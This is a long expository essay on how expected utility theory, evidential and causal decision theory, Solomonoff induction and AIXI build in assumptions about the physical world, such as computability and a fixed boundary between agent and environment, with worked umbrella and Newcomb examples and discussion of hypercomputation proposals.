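# How assumptions about the physical world are built into formal theories of agency

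## Five formal theories of agency and where they place the world

A formal theory of agency is a mathematical account of how an agent should form beliefs and choose what to do. An agent is anything that acts on its surroundings and gets information back, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a computer program. Economists use these theories to model buyers and insurers, philosophers to work out what makes a choice rational, and computer scientists to state what an ideal artificial agent would compute.

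The five theories are expected utility theory, evidential decision theory (EDT), causal decision theory (CDT), Solomonoff induction and AIXI. The first three concern a single choice by an agent that already has beliefs. Solomonoff induction is a theory of prediction. AIXI combines prediction and choice in an agent that learns and acts throughout its lifetime.

All five theories are mathematical, so no discovery in physics could refute their theorems, but physics does affect whether a theorem's conditions hold for anything real. A proof that some method of learning succeeds may require that a computer program could generate everything the learner will ever see. A rule for choosing may require that an act leaves the past unchanged. Each of these conditions is a claim about the agent's environment (everything outside the agent that takes its actions and returns what it perceives), though a reader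 can follow the whole proof without noticing the claim.

### Expected utility

The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In expected utility theory, an agent should choose an act with the highest expected utility.

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory its standard form in 1954. As Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, sets it out, a decision problem in Savage's form has three ingredients. States are conditions outside the agent's control that matter to the choice. Outcomes are the things the agent cares about. Acts are functions from states to outcomes, so that once the state is settled, each act leads to exactly one outcome. In symbols,

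$$EU(A)=\sum_{s} P(s)\,U(A,s),$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ and $U(A,s)$ is the utility, a number for how good the outcome of act $A$ is in that state. Savage wanted a state to include everything that might be relevant to the agent. Nobody can write that down for a real choice, so people work with coarser tables and hope that the finer one would give the same answer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a small example, a walker who is wondering whether to carry an umbrella.

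| | It rains (probability 0.6) | It stays dry (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 |

Taking the umbrella is worth 5 in either column. Leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the three values were 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10, the ranking of outcomes would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would be worth 4.4 and taking it only 4.

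The probabilities can be either the walker's degrees of belief or objective chances of the weather. In both cases, the column headings cover everything the walker does not control, and each heading has one probability that applies to both rows.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

Assigning each state a single probability, whatever the act, causes no problems when states and acts are unconnected, as with the weather and carrying an umbrella. If they are connected, a decision theory needs a definition of "the probability of this outcome if I do that". Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) define it differently.

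EDT, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out in 1965, uses ordinary conditional probability:

$$EU(A)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid A)\,U(o),\qquad P(o\mid A)=\frac{P(o \wedge A)}{P(A)}.$$

Here $o$ ranges over outcomes, and $P(o\mid A)$ is the probability of $o$ among the possibilities in which the agent does $A$. The agent treats its own act as evidence about the outcome, and rates the act by how good an outcome it would expect on learning that it had done $A$.

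CDT counts only what the act would bring about. David Lewis, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), argued that the simpler, noncausal theory does not always give the right answers. In Lewis's version the agent spreads its probability over dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis is a full account of how the things an agent cares about depend causally on its acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the formula as

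$$EU(A)=\sum_{i} P(K_i)\,U(K_i \wedge A),$$

with one $K_i$ for each dependency hypothesis. Lewis was not the first. Robert Stalnaker had suggested in a 1972 letter to him that the weights should be the probabilities of conditionals ("if I did this, that would happen"), and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978. The versions give the same advice wherever their background assumptions hold.

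A third notation makes it easiest to see where the two theories part. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, suppose that a hidden state $s$ may influence both the agent's act $a$ and what the agent then perceives, the percept $e$. The probability that each theory gives to the percept is

$$\text{EDT:}\quad P(e\mid a)=\sum_{s}P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a)$$

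$$\text{CDT:}\quad P(e\mid do(a))=\sum_{s}P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s).$$

The expression $do(a)$ stands for an intervention that sets a variable in a causal model directly, cutting it off from its own causes. The two lines differ in one factor, the probability of the hidden state. An EDT agent updates this probability based on the act it is considering, and a CDT agent does not.

That factor makes a large difference to the payoff in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding £1,000 and a closed one, and may take either the closed box alone or both. The night before, a very accurate predictor studied the agent. She put £1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both.

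The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through the case for an agent who is 95 percent confident in the prediction and values money in proportion to its amount. Under EDT, taking only the closed box is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000. Taking both boxes is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000, so an EDT agent takes only the closed box.

A CDT agent assumes that the million is either already in the box or not, and that nothing it does now can change that. Let $x$ be the probability that the million is there. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000$x$, and taking both is worth 1,000,000$x$ + 1,000. Taking both is worth 1,000 more for every value of $x$, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the agent's choice.

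People who favour one box point out that almost everyone who took one box left with a million, and almost everyone who took two left with a thousand. People who favour two reply that a friend who could see into the closed box and wanted you to do well would advise you to take both, whatever she saw. On this view, the one-boxers got rich because the closed box happened to be full, not because they chose well. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 31.4 percent favoured two boxes, 21.3 percent favoured one, and nearly half favoured neither.

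The story is artificial, but its structure is less so. With these sums and a predictor equally accurate about both choices, EDT favours taking one box if the accuracy is above 50.05 percent. Everitt and colleagues note that a predictor need not be much better than chance if the stakes are high enough, and they mention employers guessing who will prove trustworthy and predictors with access to an AI's source code. They also describe a case that counts against EDT instead. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and, separately, makes them ill. Stroking a kitten is pleasant and harmless, but it is evidence of infection, so an EDT agent avoids it.

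Both camps accept every fact in these stories but disagree about what to hold fixed when supposing that the agent does one thing or another. The idea of a weighted average cannot settle that disagreement. Savage's formula cannot represent Newcomb's problem until someone specifies how the probabilities relate to the acts, which requires taking a side.

### Solomonoff's universal prior

The three decision theories assume an agent that already has probabilities. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to get them that treats a possible world as something a computer could run.

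The computer here is a Turing machine, an idealised device with a finite table of instructions, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a tape that never runs out. A quantity is computable if some Turing machine can calculate it to any chosen accuracy and then stop. A universal Turing machine can produce the same output as any other Turing machine if it has the right program on its input tape.

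Now fill the input tape of a universal machine with the results of fair coin flips and see what comes out. Solomonoff's universal prior is the probability that the output begins with a given string of symbols. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, writes it as

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The string $x$ is the data so far, a finite sequence of zeros and ones. $U$ is the universal machine and $p$ is a program. The condition $U(p)=x*$ selects programs whose output starts with $x$ and continues in any way, excluding those that merely add unread symbols to a shorter program. The length of $p$ in bits is $\ell(p)$, and $2^{-\ell(p)}$ is the probability that coin flips spell out exactly that program. A program that is ten bits shorter therefore gets 1,024 times the weight. The predicted probability that the next symbol after $x$ is 1 is $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$.

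A program may print three symbols and then compute forever without printing a fourth. Its weight counts towards the three-symbol string but not towards any longer one. So $\xi$ is a semimeasure, meaning that its probabilities may sum to less than one. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, state the condition for a semimeasure as $\nu(x)\geq\sum_{b}\nu(xb)$, where $b$ runs over the possible next symbols. If a string has probability 0.5 and its two continuations have 0.3 and 0.1, the missing 0.1 is the probability that nothing follows.

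Wyeth and Hutter give a second construction, equal to the first up to a constant factor. It is a weighted sum of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, with every weight positive. A semimeasure is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it ever more closely from below, even if the program cannot compute how close the approximation is. This form shows the hypothesis class, which is the set of possible worlds to which a learner gives some probability. For Solomonoff's predictor, the class contains every lower semicomputable way of producing a sequence. Solomonoff proved that the predictions converge on the true probabilities whenever those are computable.

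### AIXI

Hutter's AIXI adds actions to the predictor, which only observes. Hutter models the agent and environment as two Turing machines that share two tapes. The agent writes actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each percept consists of an observation and a numerical reward, whose total the agent tries to maximize. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access.

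If the agent knew the environment's program, it could find the best policy by trying every way of behaving, adding up the rewards and keeping the best. Hutter calls that assumption unrealistic and replaces the known program with a probability distribution over programs. The distribution can be read in two ways, and the formulas are the same on both. The environment may really behave by chance, or it may be deterministic, meaning that its state at one time, together with the laws, fixes its state at all times. If it is deterministic, the probabilities measure only the agent's ignorance of which program is running. Hutter treats the existence of truly random processes as a difficult question and remarks that quantum indeterminacy comes very close.

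Hutter's last step is to weight each environment program by its length, as in the universal prior. With $a$ for actions and $e$ for percepts, the action AIXI takes in cycle $k$ is

$$a_k^{*}=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $q$ is an environment program, and $q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}$ means that $q$ returns the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$ when given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. Actions and percepts from before cycle $k$ are fixed at their actual values, which excludes every program that fails to reproduce the past. The inner sum is the total weight of the remaining programs that are consistent with one possible future. The bracket adds the rewards $r_k$ to $r_m$ in that future, up to the last cycle $m$, the horizon. The alternating $\sum$ and $\max$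 represent planning, in which the agent averages over what the environment might return and assumes the best reply to it, repeating this until the horizon. The outermost $\arg\max$ picks the action for which the whole expression is largest.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) states that no agent gets a higher expected reward than AIXI when environments are weighted by the universal prior, although other agents can get more reward in some environments. AIXI is incomputable, so nobody can build it, and researchers use it as a limiting case.

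### One umbrella in five formulas

We can now apply all five theories to the walker's decision. We have already seen that expected utility theory favors taking the umbrella, which has an expected utility of 5, compared with 4 for leaving it.

EDT and CDT disagree if the walker has a bad knee that aches slightly when air pressure falls, and on those days she tends to take the umbrella without knowing why. She takes it on half of all days. It rains on 90 percent of those days and on 30 percent of the others, so the overall chance of rain is still 0.6. If she follows EDT, she treats leaving the umbrella as a sign of good weather. Leaving it is then worth 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7 and taking it is worth 5, so she leaves it at home. If she follows CDT, she keeps the chance of rain at 0.6 for both acts, because the umbrella does not affect the weather, and she takes it. An EDT walker who noticed the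 ache would have the evidence before choosing, and her act would add nothing to it. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, discuss Ellery Eells's argument that enough self-knowledge of this sort protects EDT in most cases, and they construct a case in which they say it fails.

Solomonoff induction does not include acts, so it can only forecast. If 1 stands for a wet day and 0 for a dry one, the past eight days might read 11011011. In this simplified example, only two programs fit that record. One is 10 bits long and repeats 110 forever, so it predicts a dry day tomorrow. The other is 14 bits long and predicts rain. The shorter program has 16 times the weight of the longer one, so the probability of a dry day is 16/17, or about 0.94. The walker still needs one of the decision theories to turn that probability into a choice.

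AIXI also admits programs in which the weather depends on what the walker does. Suppose that by coincidence she left the umbrella at home on exactly the six wet days. Then a program in which it rains whenever the umbrella stays at home also fits the record. If this program is 12 bits long, the three programs' weights become 16, 4 and 1. With a horizon of one day, leaving the umbrella is worth 10 × 16/21, about 7.6, against 5 for taking it. With a longer horizon, leaving it has a further benefit, because only a day without the umbrella would distinguish the first program from the third.

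The same rain sits in a different place in each formula:

| Theory | What the rain is | What someone must supply first |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | a state, at the head of a column | the list of states and their probabilities |
| EDT | an event with a probability conditional on the act | joint probabilities for weather and acts, with no act at zero |
| CDT | part of a dependency hypothesis | a view of what the act does and does not cause |
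| Solomonoff induction | a symbol in the output of a program | a universal machine and a way to write weather as symbols |
| AIXI | a percept on an input channel, from a program that reads the acts | the machine, fixed sets of actions and percepts, a reward and a horizon |

### Three ways to build in an assumption

Some assumptions are part of a theory's definition, and if one of them fails, the theory gives no verdict. EDT divides by the probability of the act, so it gives no value to an act with probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate enough description of a deterministic agent gives probability zero to every act but one. CDT needs causal structure, and Everitt and colleagues note that $do(a)$ is meaningful only once a causal graph is specified. AIXI needs the two shared tapes, which form a Cartesian boundary, a fixed division between agent and environment that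 only actions and percepts cross. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares such an agent to someone playing a video game.

Other assumptions are used only in proofs. The universal prior assigns a number to every finite string, including the opening of a sequence that no program could generate. Solomonoff assumes computability in order to prove convergence. In an uncomputable world the predictor would still make forecasts, and they might be good, but the theorem would give no reason to expect that. A different proof can sometimes do without such an assumption. Hutter assumes throughout that percepts, actions, rewards and horizon are all finite or bounded, and adds that many of the theorems still hold when some of these limits are removed. His limit on actions also guarantees that the maximum in AIXI's definition exists.

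The conclusions people draw from a theory can also depend on a physical assumption that is absent from its mathematics. The optimality results for AIXI concern computable environments. To extend them to every physically realizable environment, Genewein and colleagues add the premise that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process with finite resources. They describe this premise as widely accepted, though not undisputed, and mention Roger Penrose's proposal that consciousness may involve incomputable physics. No theorem about AIXI uses the premise, so the theorems would still hold if it were false, but they would not cover some of the environments people care about.

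One assumption may occupy different positions in different theories. Causal structure is part of the definition of CDT, while in EDT it matters only so far as it shaped the agent's probabilities. Nine assumptions about the world enter the five theories in at least one of these ways:

- A computer program could generate what the agent perceives, or the probabilities of what it perceives.
- The agent stands outside its environment and touches it only through actions and percepts.
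- The environment contains nothing with as much computing power as the agent.
- The agent can recover from its mistakes and has unlimited time to learn.
- More than one act is open to the agent, even if the past and the laws fix which one it will take.
- Causes come before their effects.
- Physical facts are definite, and anyone who has a piece of information can copy it.
- States do not depend on acts, and the values at stake are finite.
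- One fixed vocabulary of states and objects is enough to describe the world.

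## A computable world

Solomonoff's convergence theorem assumes only that the true probabilities are computable. *The New AI* calls this assumption "apparently harmless", and it appears in a single line of the proof.

### From one inequality to an error bound

Call the true law $\mu$, so that $\mu(x)$ is the probability that the data begin with the string $x$. If $\mu$ is computable, some program calculates it. The length in bits of the shortest such program is the law's Kolmogorov complexity, $K(\mu)$, or $K$ for short. In the weighted-sum form of the universal prior, Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, sets the weight of each hypothesis $\nu$ at $2^{-K(\nu)}$:

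$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)\;\geq\;2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x).$$

No term in the sum is negative, so the total is at least as large as the term for the true law $\mu$. This inequality is called dominance. If no program computes $\mu$, the sum has no such term and the first step of the proof fails.

If the true law of the walker's weather is the 10-bit program that repeats 110, dominance keeps the prior probability of the actual record at or above $2^{-10}$, or 1/1,024, however long the record grows. That probability is the product of the probabilities that the predictor assigned to each day's actual weather. Since the product never falls below 1/1,024, the daily probabilities must approach 1, and their shortfalls from 1 add up to at most ln 1,024, about 6.9, over the infinite future.

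When the law gives only probabilities, the predictor has to match those probabilities. Solomonoff published a bound for this case in 1978, and Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, sets out the derivation for sequences of zeros and ones. Let $y_t$ be the true probability that symbol $t$ is a 1, given the symbols before it, and let $z_t$ be the predicted probability. Taking logarithms of the dominance inequality gives, for every string of length $n$,

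$$\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}\leq K\ln 2.$$

Both $\mu$ and $\xi$ are products of step-by-step probabilities, so the left side is a sum of $n$ terms, one per symbol. Now average over the strings that the true law produces. Each term becomes the average of a quantity called the relative entropy, which measures how far $z_t$ lies from $y_t$ and is never negative. A standard inequality compares it with the squared error:

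$$2(y_t-z_t)^2\;\leq\; y_t\ln\frac{y_t}{z_t}+(1-y_t)\ln\frac{1-y_t}{1-z_t}.$$

Adding up over all time gives the result:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\big[(y_t-z_t)^2\big]\;\leq\;\frac{K\ln 2}{2}.$$

The universal prior is a semimeasure, so its raw predictions for 0 and 1 may sum to less than one. Hutter rescales them to sum to one, which can only raise the probabilities and so preserves dominance. His version of the bound includes an additive constant that depends on the universal machine, which the figures here omit.

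For a law of 1,000 bits, the total expected squared error over an infinite sequence is at most 1,000 × 0.693 / 2, or about 347. An error of 0.1 in the predicted probability has a square of 0.01, so the predictor can be off by that much at most about 34,700 times on average. For an error of 0.5, the limit is about 1,390 times.

The bound does not limit when the errors occur, so after any fixed number of observations it gives no guarantee about the next one. Hutter considers an unbroken run of ones, such as a record of sunrises. The predictor gives a break after $n$ ones a probability of roughly $2^{-K(n)}$, where $K(n)$ is the complexity of $n$. This probability is therefore higher on day $2^{20}$, which has a short description, than on a typical day nearby. The bound can also be far too loose. If the data are one picture repeated forever and the picture takes a million bits to describe, the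 bound allows on the order of a million errors, but Hutter shows that only a few occur after the first copy.

### Laws of chance and uncomputable coins

The theorem does not assume determinism. $K$ is the length of a program that calculates probabilities, and for a fair coin this program can be very short, since the probability is always one half. With probability one, no program prints the infinite sequence of heads and tails that a fair coin produces, because there are uncountably many such sequences and only countably many programs. The predictor learns that heads and tails each have a probability of one half, but it never learns to foresee the flips, and no other predictor could do better.

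Deterministic programs alone can model chance. For each possible record of $n$ coin flips, there is one program of the form "print the following $n$ bits". These programs all have the same length, so they have equal weight, just as a fair coin makes every record equally likely. This is why the two constructions of the universal prior agree up to a constant factor.

When the true law involves chance, even a predictor that knows it will make mistakes, so it is useful to compare Solomonoff's predictor with that informed one. Suppose that both guess each symbol at random, using the probabilities they assign. Hutter proves that if the informed predictor makes $E$ errors on average, Solomonoff's makes fewer than $H+\sqrt{2EH}$ more, where $H$ is about $K\ln 2$. For a 1,000-bit law and a million errors by the informed predictor, the bound is about 38,000 extra errors, or under 4 percent.

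Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability whose digits no program can produce. No hypothesis in the class matches this probability exactly, and the universal prior does not dominate the true law. But the class contains Laplace's rule, which predicts heads with probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ flips. If loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, Hutter shows that the universal prior's loss exceeds this rule's by at most a constant. The rule's expected loss, compared with knowing the bias, grows only as $\tfrac12\ln n$ plus a constant. The growing part is about 6.9 after a million flips and 10.4 after a billion. It grows slowly because $n$ flips reveal the bias only to within about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and describing a number to that precision takes few bits, whether or not its later digits are computable.

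### The physical Church–Turing thesis

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed that a Turing machine can compute anything that a person could work out by following fixed rules. The physical Church–Turing thesis is a similar claim about matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* separates a bold version from a modest one. The bold version is that a Turing machine can compute any physical process. The modest version is that a Turing machine can compute any function computed by a device that someone could use as a computer. The user of such a device must be able to choose the question, read the answer without error and repeat the run.

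The evidence so far supports the modest thesis. Every computing machine that people have built computes only what a Turing machine can. In 1980 Robin Gandy argued that this must be true of any machine made of discrete parts, provided there are limits on how small the parts can be and how fast they can move. Two physics-inspired models of computing, an idealised computer made of colliding billiard balls and one made of quantum circuits, also compute exactly the functions that Turing machines compute, though the quantum one is probably much faster on some problems.

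The bold thesis has easier counterexamples. Radioactive decay produces a sequence of clicks that, with probability one, no program can print. If positions and speeds are continuous, almost all of their exact values are uncomputable.

Neither example is a serious problem for Solomonoff induction. Decay follows probabilities that a program can calculate, and an uncomputable constant of nature adds only a slowly growing loss if it enters the laws smoothly, as a coin's bias does. The theorem assumes less than the bold thesis, since it requires only that the probabilities of what the agent perceives be computable. The modest thesis does not guarantee this, because the data may come from processes that nobody could use as a computer. The serious threat would be a law of nature that produced an endless supply of uncomputable facts from a computable starting point.

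### Waves, black holes and time loops

Most proposals for such a law use the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. Turing proved that no program can do this correctly for all programs. If a program halts, running it will eventually show that, but running a program can never show that it runs forever.

In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards constructed a starting shape for the three-dimensional wave equation of classical physics that a program can calculate to any accuracy, although no program can do the same for the wave one unit of time later. This is possible because waves can focus. If a spherically symmetric wave starts at rest with height $f(r)$ at distance $r$ from the centre, and travels at speed 1, the height at the centre at time $t$ is $f(t)+t\,f'(t)$. The later height therefore depends on the slope of the starting shape, which may be uncomputable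 even when the shape is computable.

Such a shape can be built by numbering all programs and adding together ripples centred at distance 1. Each program $n$ that halts after $s$ steps contributes a ripple with a slope of $2^{-n}$ at that point and a width of about $2^{-s}$. Programs that take a long time to halt contribute only low ripples, so the height can be computed to any desired accuracy by running the programs for a limited time. The slope at distance 1, however, is the sum of $2^{-n}$ over every program that halts. Its $n$th binary digit is 1 exactly when program $n$ halts, so computing the slope would solve the halting problem.

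Using such a wave would require preparing ripples of unlimited fineness and then measuring a height to unlimited precision. Matter made of atoms has no such ripples, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no evidence that anyone can prepare or measure a quantity that exactly. The result shows that a standard equation can fail to preserve computability, but it gives little reason to think that any agent will observe the effect.

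General relativity offers a different route. In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, a computer can run for an infinite time along its own path, while an observer takes a finite time to reach a point whose past contains the computer's entire history. The computer runs a program and sends a signal if the program halts. An observer who reaches that point without receiving a signal knows that the program never halts. *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times* applies this to a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory, so the observer would learn in finite time whether the axioms are consistent.

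These spacetimes are solutions of Einstein's equations and include the idealised interior of a rotating black hole. In that case, the computer stays outside the hole and the observer falls in. According to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018), the tidal forces in a slowly rotating hole would be negligible, so they need not crush the observer. *The Computational Status of Physics* (2008) objects that such spacetimes violate cosmic censorship, Roger Penrose's conjecture that physics does not allow exposed regions where the past fails to determine what happens.

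Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue that quantum effects prevent the scheme from working. One Malament–Hogarth spacetime is anti-de Sitter space, which has a negative cosmological constant. The computer must accelerate there, and an accelerating object meets warm radiation. If the computer can withstand particles up to energy $E$ and the radiation has temperature $T$, it survives for a time of the order of $e^{E/T}$ in suitable units. This time may be enormous, but the scheme needs it to be infinite.

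A real black hole evaporates. Someone could prevent this by surrounding it with radiation at its own temperature, but the computer would then sit in that radiation and eventually burn as well. Borsten and Kim conclude that, over long periods, the logarithm of the speed-up per unit of the observer's time is at most a constant times the energy the equipment can withstand. Parts of their argument depend on unproved conjectures about quantum gravity, and they set aside observers made of pure information that travel as light signals.

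A closed timelike curve is a path through spacetime that returns to its own past. David Deutsch proposed in 1991 that such loops avoid paradoxes because events on them follow a probability distribution that the loop leaves unchanged. The grandfather paradox, for example, becomes consistent if the time traveller is born with probability one half. *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves* (Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini, 2016) proves that a computer with a loop of this kind can solve the halting problem.

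Their loop carries a string that may be a record of the first steps of some program. The computer treats the string as follows:

- If it is a correct record that ends with the program halting, leave it alone.
- If it is a correct record in which the program has not yet halted, add one more step with probability one half, and otherwise go back to the starting record.
- If it is anything else, replace it with the starting record.

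If the program halts, probability keeps flowing towards the complete record and never leaves it, so the only stable distribution puts all the probability there. If the program runs forever, the only stable distribution gives the starting record a probability of 1/2, the one-step record 1/4, the two-step record 1/8 and so on. Reading the string once therefore shows whether the program halts. The proof extends to every problem an ordinary computer could solve with access to a halting-problem solver, but no further, even for quantum computers.

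The time loop must accept strings of any length, because a loop with a size limit only gives faster solutions to problems that ordinary computers can already solve. Aaronson and colleagues mention the worry that the consistent history that actually occurs might be one in which the computer never turns on. Under a rival model of time travel, from Seth Lloyd and others, the extra power disappears unless the model allows computations that never finish to be ignored. Creating a loop also seems to require exotic conditions such as negative energy density. Aaronson and colleagues do not object if readers treat their theorem as evidence that such loops do not exist.

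### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objects that Solomonoff's prior rules out uncomputable worlds forever. The prior gives these worlds zero probability, and updating on evidence only multiplies that probability by some factor, so it stays at zero. If a device reliably answered halting questions, a person who had watched it answer thousands correctly might reasonably conclude that it solved the halting problem, but Solomonoff's predictor could never reach that conclusion.

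The usual reply uses dominance again, but without any assumption about the true law. Let $\rho$ be any computable method of prediction. It has a term in the sum, so for every string whatsoever

$$-\ln\xi(x)\;\leq\;-\ln\rho(x)+K(\rho)\ln 2.$$

The universal predictor's total loss exceeds a computable rival's by at most a constant, whatever produced the data. A human forecaster is such a rival if a program could reproduce their predictions. The person who believes in the device still cannot calculate its next answer.

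How much the predictor loses depends on which uncomputable world it faces. If the device goes through a numbered list of programs and prints 1 for each that halts and 0 for each that doesn't, the infinite sequence is uncomputable, but its beginnings have short descriptions. The first million answers can be recovered from the number of those programs that halt, by running all million side by side until that many have stopped. The rest never will. The count and the length of the list take about 20 bits each, plus some overhead. Hutter proves a bound for any sequence. At each step, the probability the predictor gave to the correct symbol falls short of 1 by some amount, and over the first $n$ symbols these amounts add up to at most ln 2 times the length of the shortest program that prints a string beginning with those symbols. For a million answers that is about 28, plus a term for the overhead.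 The predictor can do this well only because it is itself uncomputable.

A worse case is Gregory Chaitin's number $\Omega$, the probability that a universal machine halts when coin flips choose each bit of its program. Its digits are fixed, and a computer with a time loop could print them one by one. But no program much shorter than $n$ bits can print the first $n$ binary digits. On this sequence, neither the universal predictor nor any computable predictor has a lasting advantage over guessing each digit by coin flip.

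Dai's objection is therefore correct about belief but much weaker against the predictor's forecasts. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, stress that a predictor need not identify the true law to predict well. That is less satisfying for someone who wants to know what kind of world this is. The reply also establishes only that the predictor does about as well as its computable rivals, which can do no better than guess the digits of $\Omega$.

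One repair is to widen the hypothesis class. A prior over all laws computable with the help of a halting-problem solver would include a short law for the digits of $\Omega$. It would still leave out laws that are uncomputable even with that help, so the same objection would apply. The prior would also be harder to compute. Hutter's *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* examines which classes allow a universal prior, and describes Solomonoff's class as in some sense the largest for which the mixture remains in some sense computable.

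### What counts as a simple world

The prior also favors some computable worlds over others. Program lengths depend on the universal machine, and different machines make different laws short. The difference is limited because any universal machine can run another's programs after reading a translator. If the translator is 1,000 bits long, $K$ rises by at most 1,000 and the bound on total squared error by at most 347. These limits stay the same however long the sequence is, but over a short sequence the choice of machine can completely determine the predictions.

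The choice of machine can reverse the walker's forecast. On the original machine, the dry program (10 bits) has more weight than the rain program (14 bits), and the probability of a dry day is about 0.94. Suppose a new machine prints the output of the rain program if its input begins with 0, and runs the rest of the input on the old machine if it begins with 1. The new machine is still universal, but the rain program now has a 1-bit version, while the dry program needs 11 bits. Their weights are 1/2 and 1/2,048, so the probability of a dry day falls to about 0.001.

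If the dry program is true, the rain program fails tomorrow and the predictor recovers. The limit on its total shortfall rises only from 6.9 to 7.6. The theorem therefore holds on both machines with almost the same limit, even though their forecasts for tomorrow are nearly opposite. A bad choice of machine can do more lasting harm to an agent that must act before the evidence arrives.

Hutter acknowledges that predictions for short sequences can be arbitrary. He proposes putting all existing scientific knowledge in front of the new data, so that the sequence is no longer short. This works if only "reasonable" machines are considered and they can translate one another in far fewer bits than that knowledge contains. But calling a machine reasonable is already a judgement about the world. A machine whose basic instructions suit smooth fields has short programs for different laws than one whose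 instructions suit grids of cells. In 2006 the physicist Markus Müller tried to remove the choice by letting universal machines simulate one another at random and favouring those reached most often. He proved that this process has no stable distribution over all machines, so it cannot provide a neutral choice.

### Starting from induction instead of physics

In *Law without law*, Müller (2017) takes universal induction as basic and tries to recover the physical world from it, rather than asking whether the physical world lets universal induction succeed. The theory does not start with an external world. It represents an observer's state as a finite string of bits containing all the observer's memories and current observations. Its one postulate is that algorithmic probability, a version of the universal prior, fixes the chance that one state follows another. These chances are not the observer's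 beliefs. An insect walking off a table has a high chance of experiencing a fall even if it cannot believe anything.

Müller derives from this that observers will, in the long run, find themselves in what looks like an external world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws. The weighted sum behind dominance makes this plausible, because drawing data from a weighted mixture of laws gives the same chances as picking one law according to its weight and then drawing the data from that law. Simple laws have the largest weights, and after enough observations the mixture's predictions approach those of the law picked.

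The updated version, *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), applies the idea to cases where ordinary physics gives no agreed answer. One is the Boltzmann brain, an observer that a random fluctuation assembles complete with false memories. Some cosmological models imply that such observers vastly outnumber ordinary ones. Under Müller's theory, you should never bet on being one, however many there are. The theory also implies that shutting down a computer simulation does not in general end the experience of those inside it. Nobody outside the simulation could check that prediction. Müller answers that the theory also makes predictions that everyone can check, and that if those succeed, they would support the ones that can't be checked this way.

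The reversal is not independent evidence that the world is computable, because it gets that result largely by assuming computability in its postulate. Only computable laws, and the slightly wider class of lower semicomputable ones, have any weight in the mixture. *Algorithmic Idealism* also relies on versions of the Church–Turing thesis when it says that universal induction gives correct predictions in ordinary physics, and it assumes that a finite amount of classical information can describe an agent. The predictions also still depend on the choice of machine. *Law without law* replaces a single probability distribution with a countable set of distributions that agree in the long run, but these can still give different probabilities for what a particular observer will experience next.

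## An agent outside its environment

Solomonoff's predictor only receives data, so the theory can leave the predictor's location in the world unspecified. AIXI also acts, and anything that acts in the real world is a physical object that other things can inspect, damage or switch off. AIXI's definition does not allow for this.

### What the boundary rules out

The agent in this theory is a policy $\pi$, a function that takes the history of actions and percepts and returns the next action. An environment is a function $\nu$ that takes a sequence of actions and returns probabilities for the percepts, $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$. The policy does not appear in that expression, so two agents that take the same actions get the same percept probabilities. The environment cannot read or rewrite the agent's program, and $\pi$ still determines the next action whatever percepts the environment returns.

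Suppose a guard gives a prize only to a robot whose memory holds a certain one-line program that does nothing. A robot running AIXI can also do nothing, but it gets no prize because its memory holds AIXI instead. No single function from actions to percepts describes this guard, because two robots that behave identically get different results.

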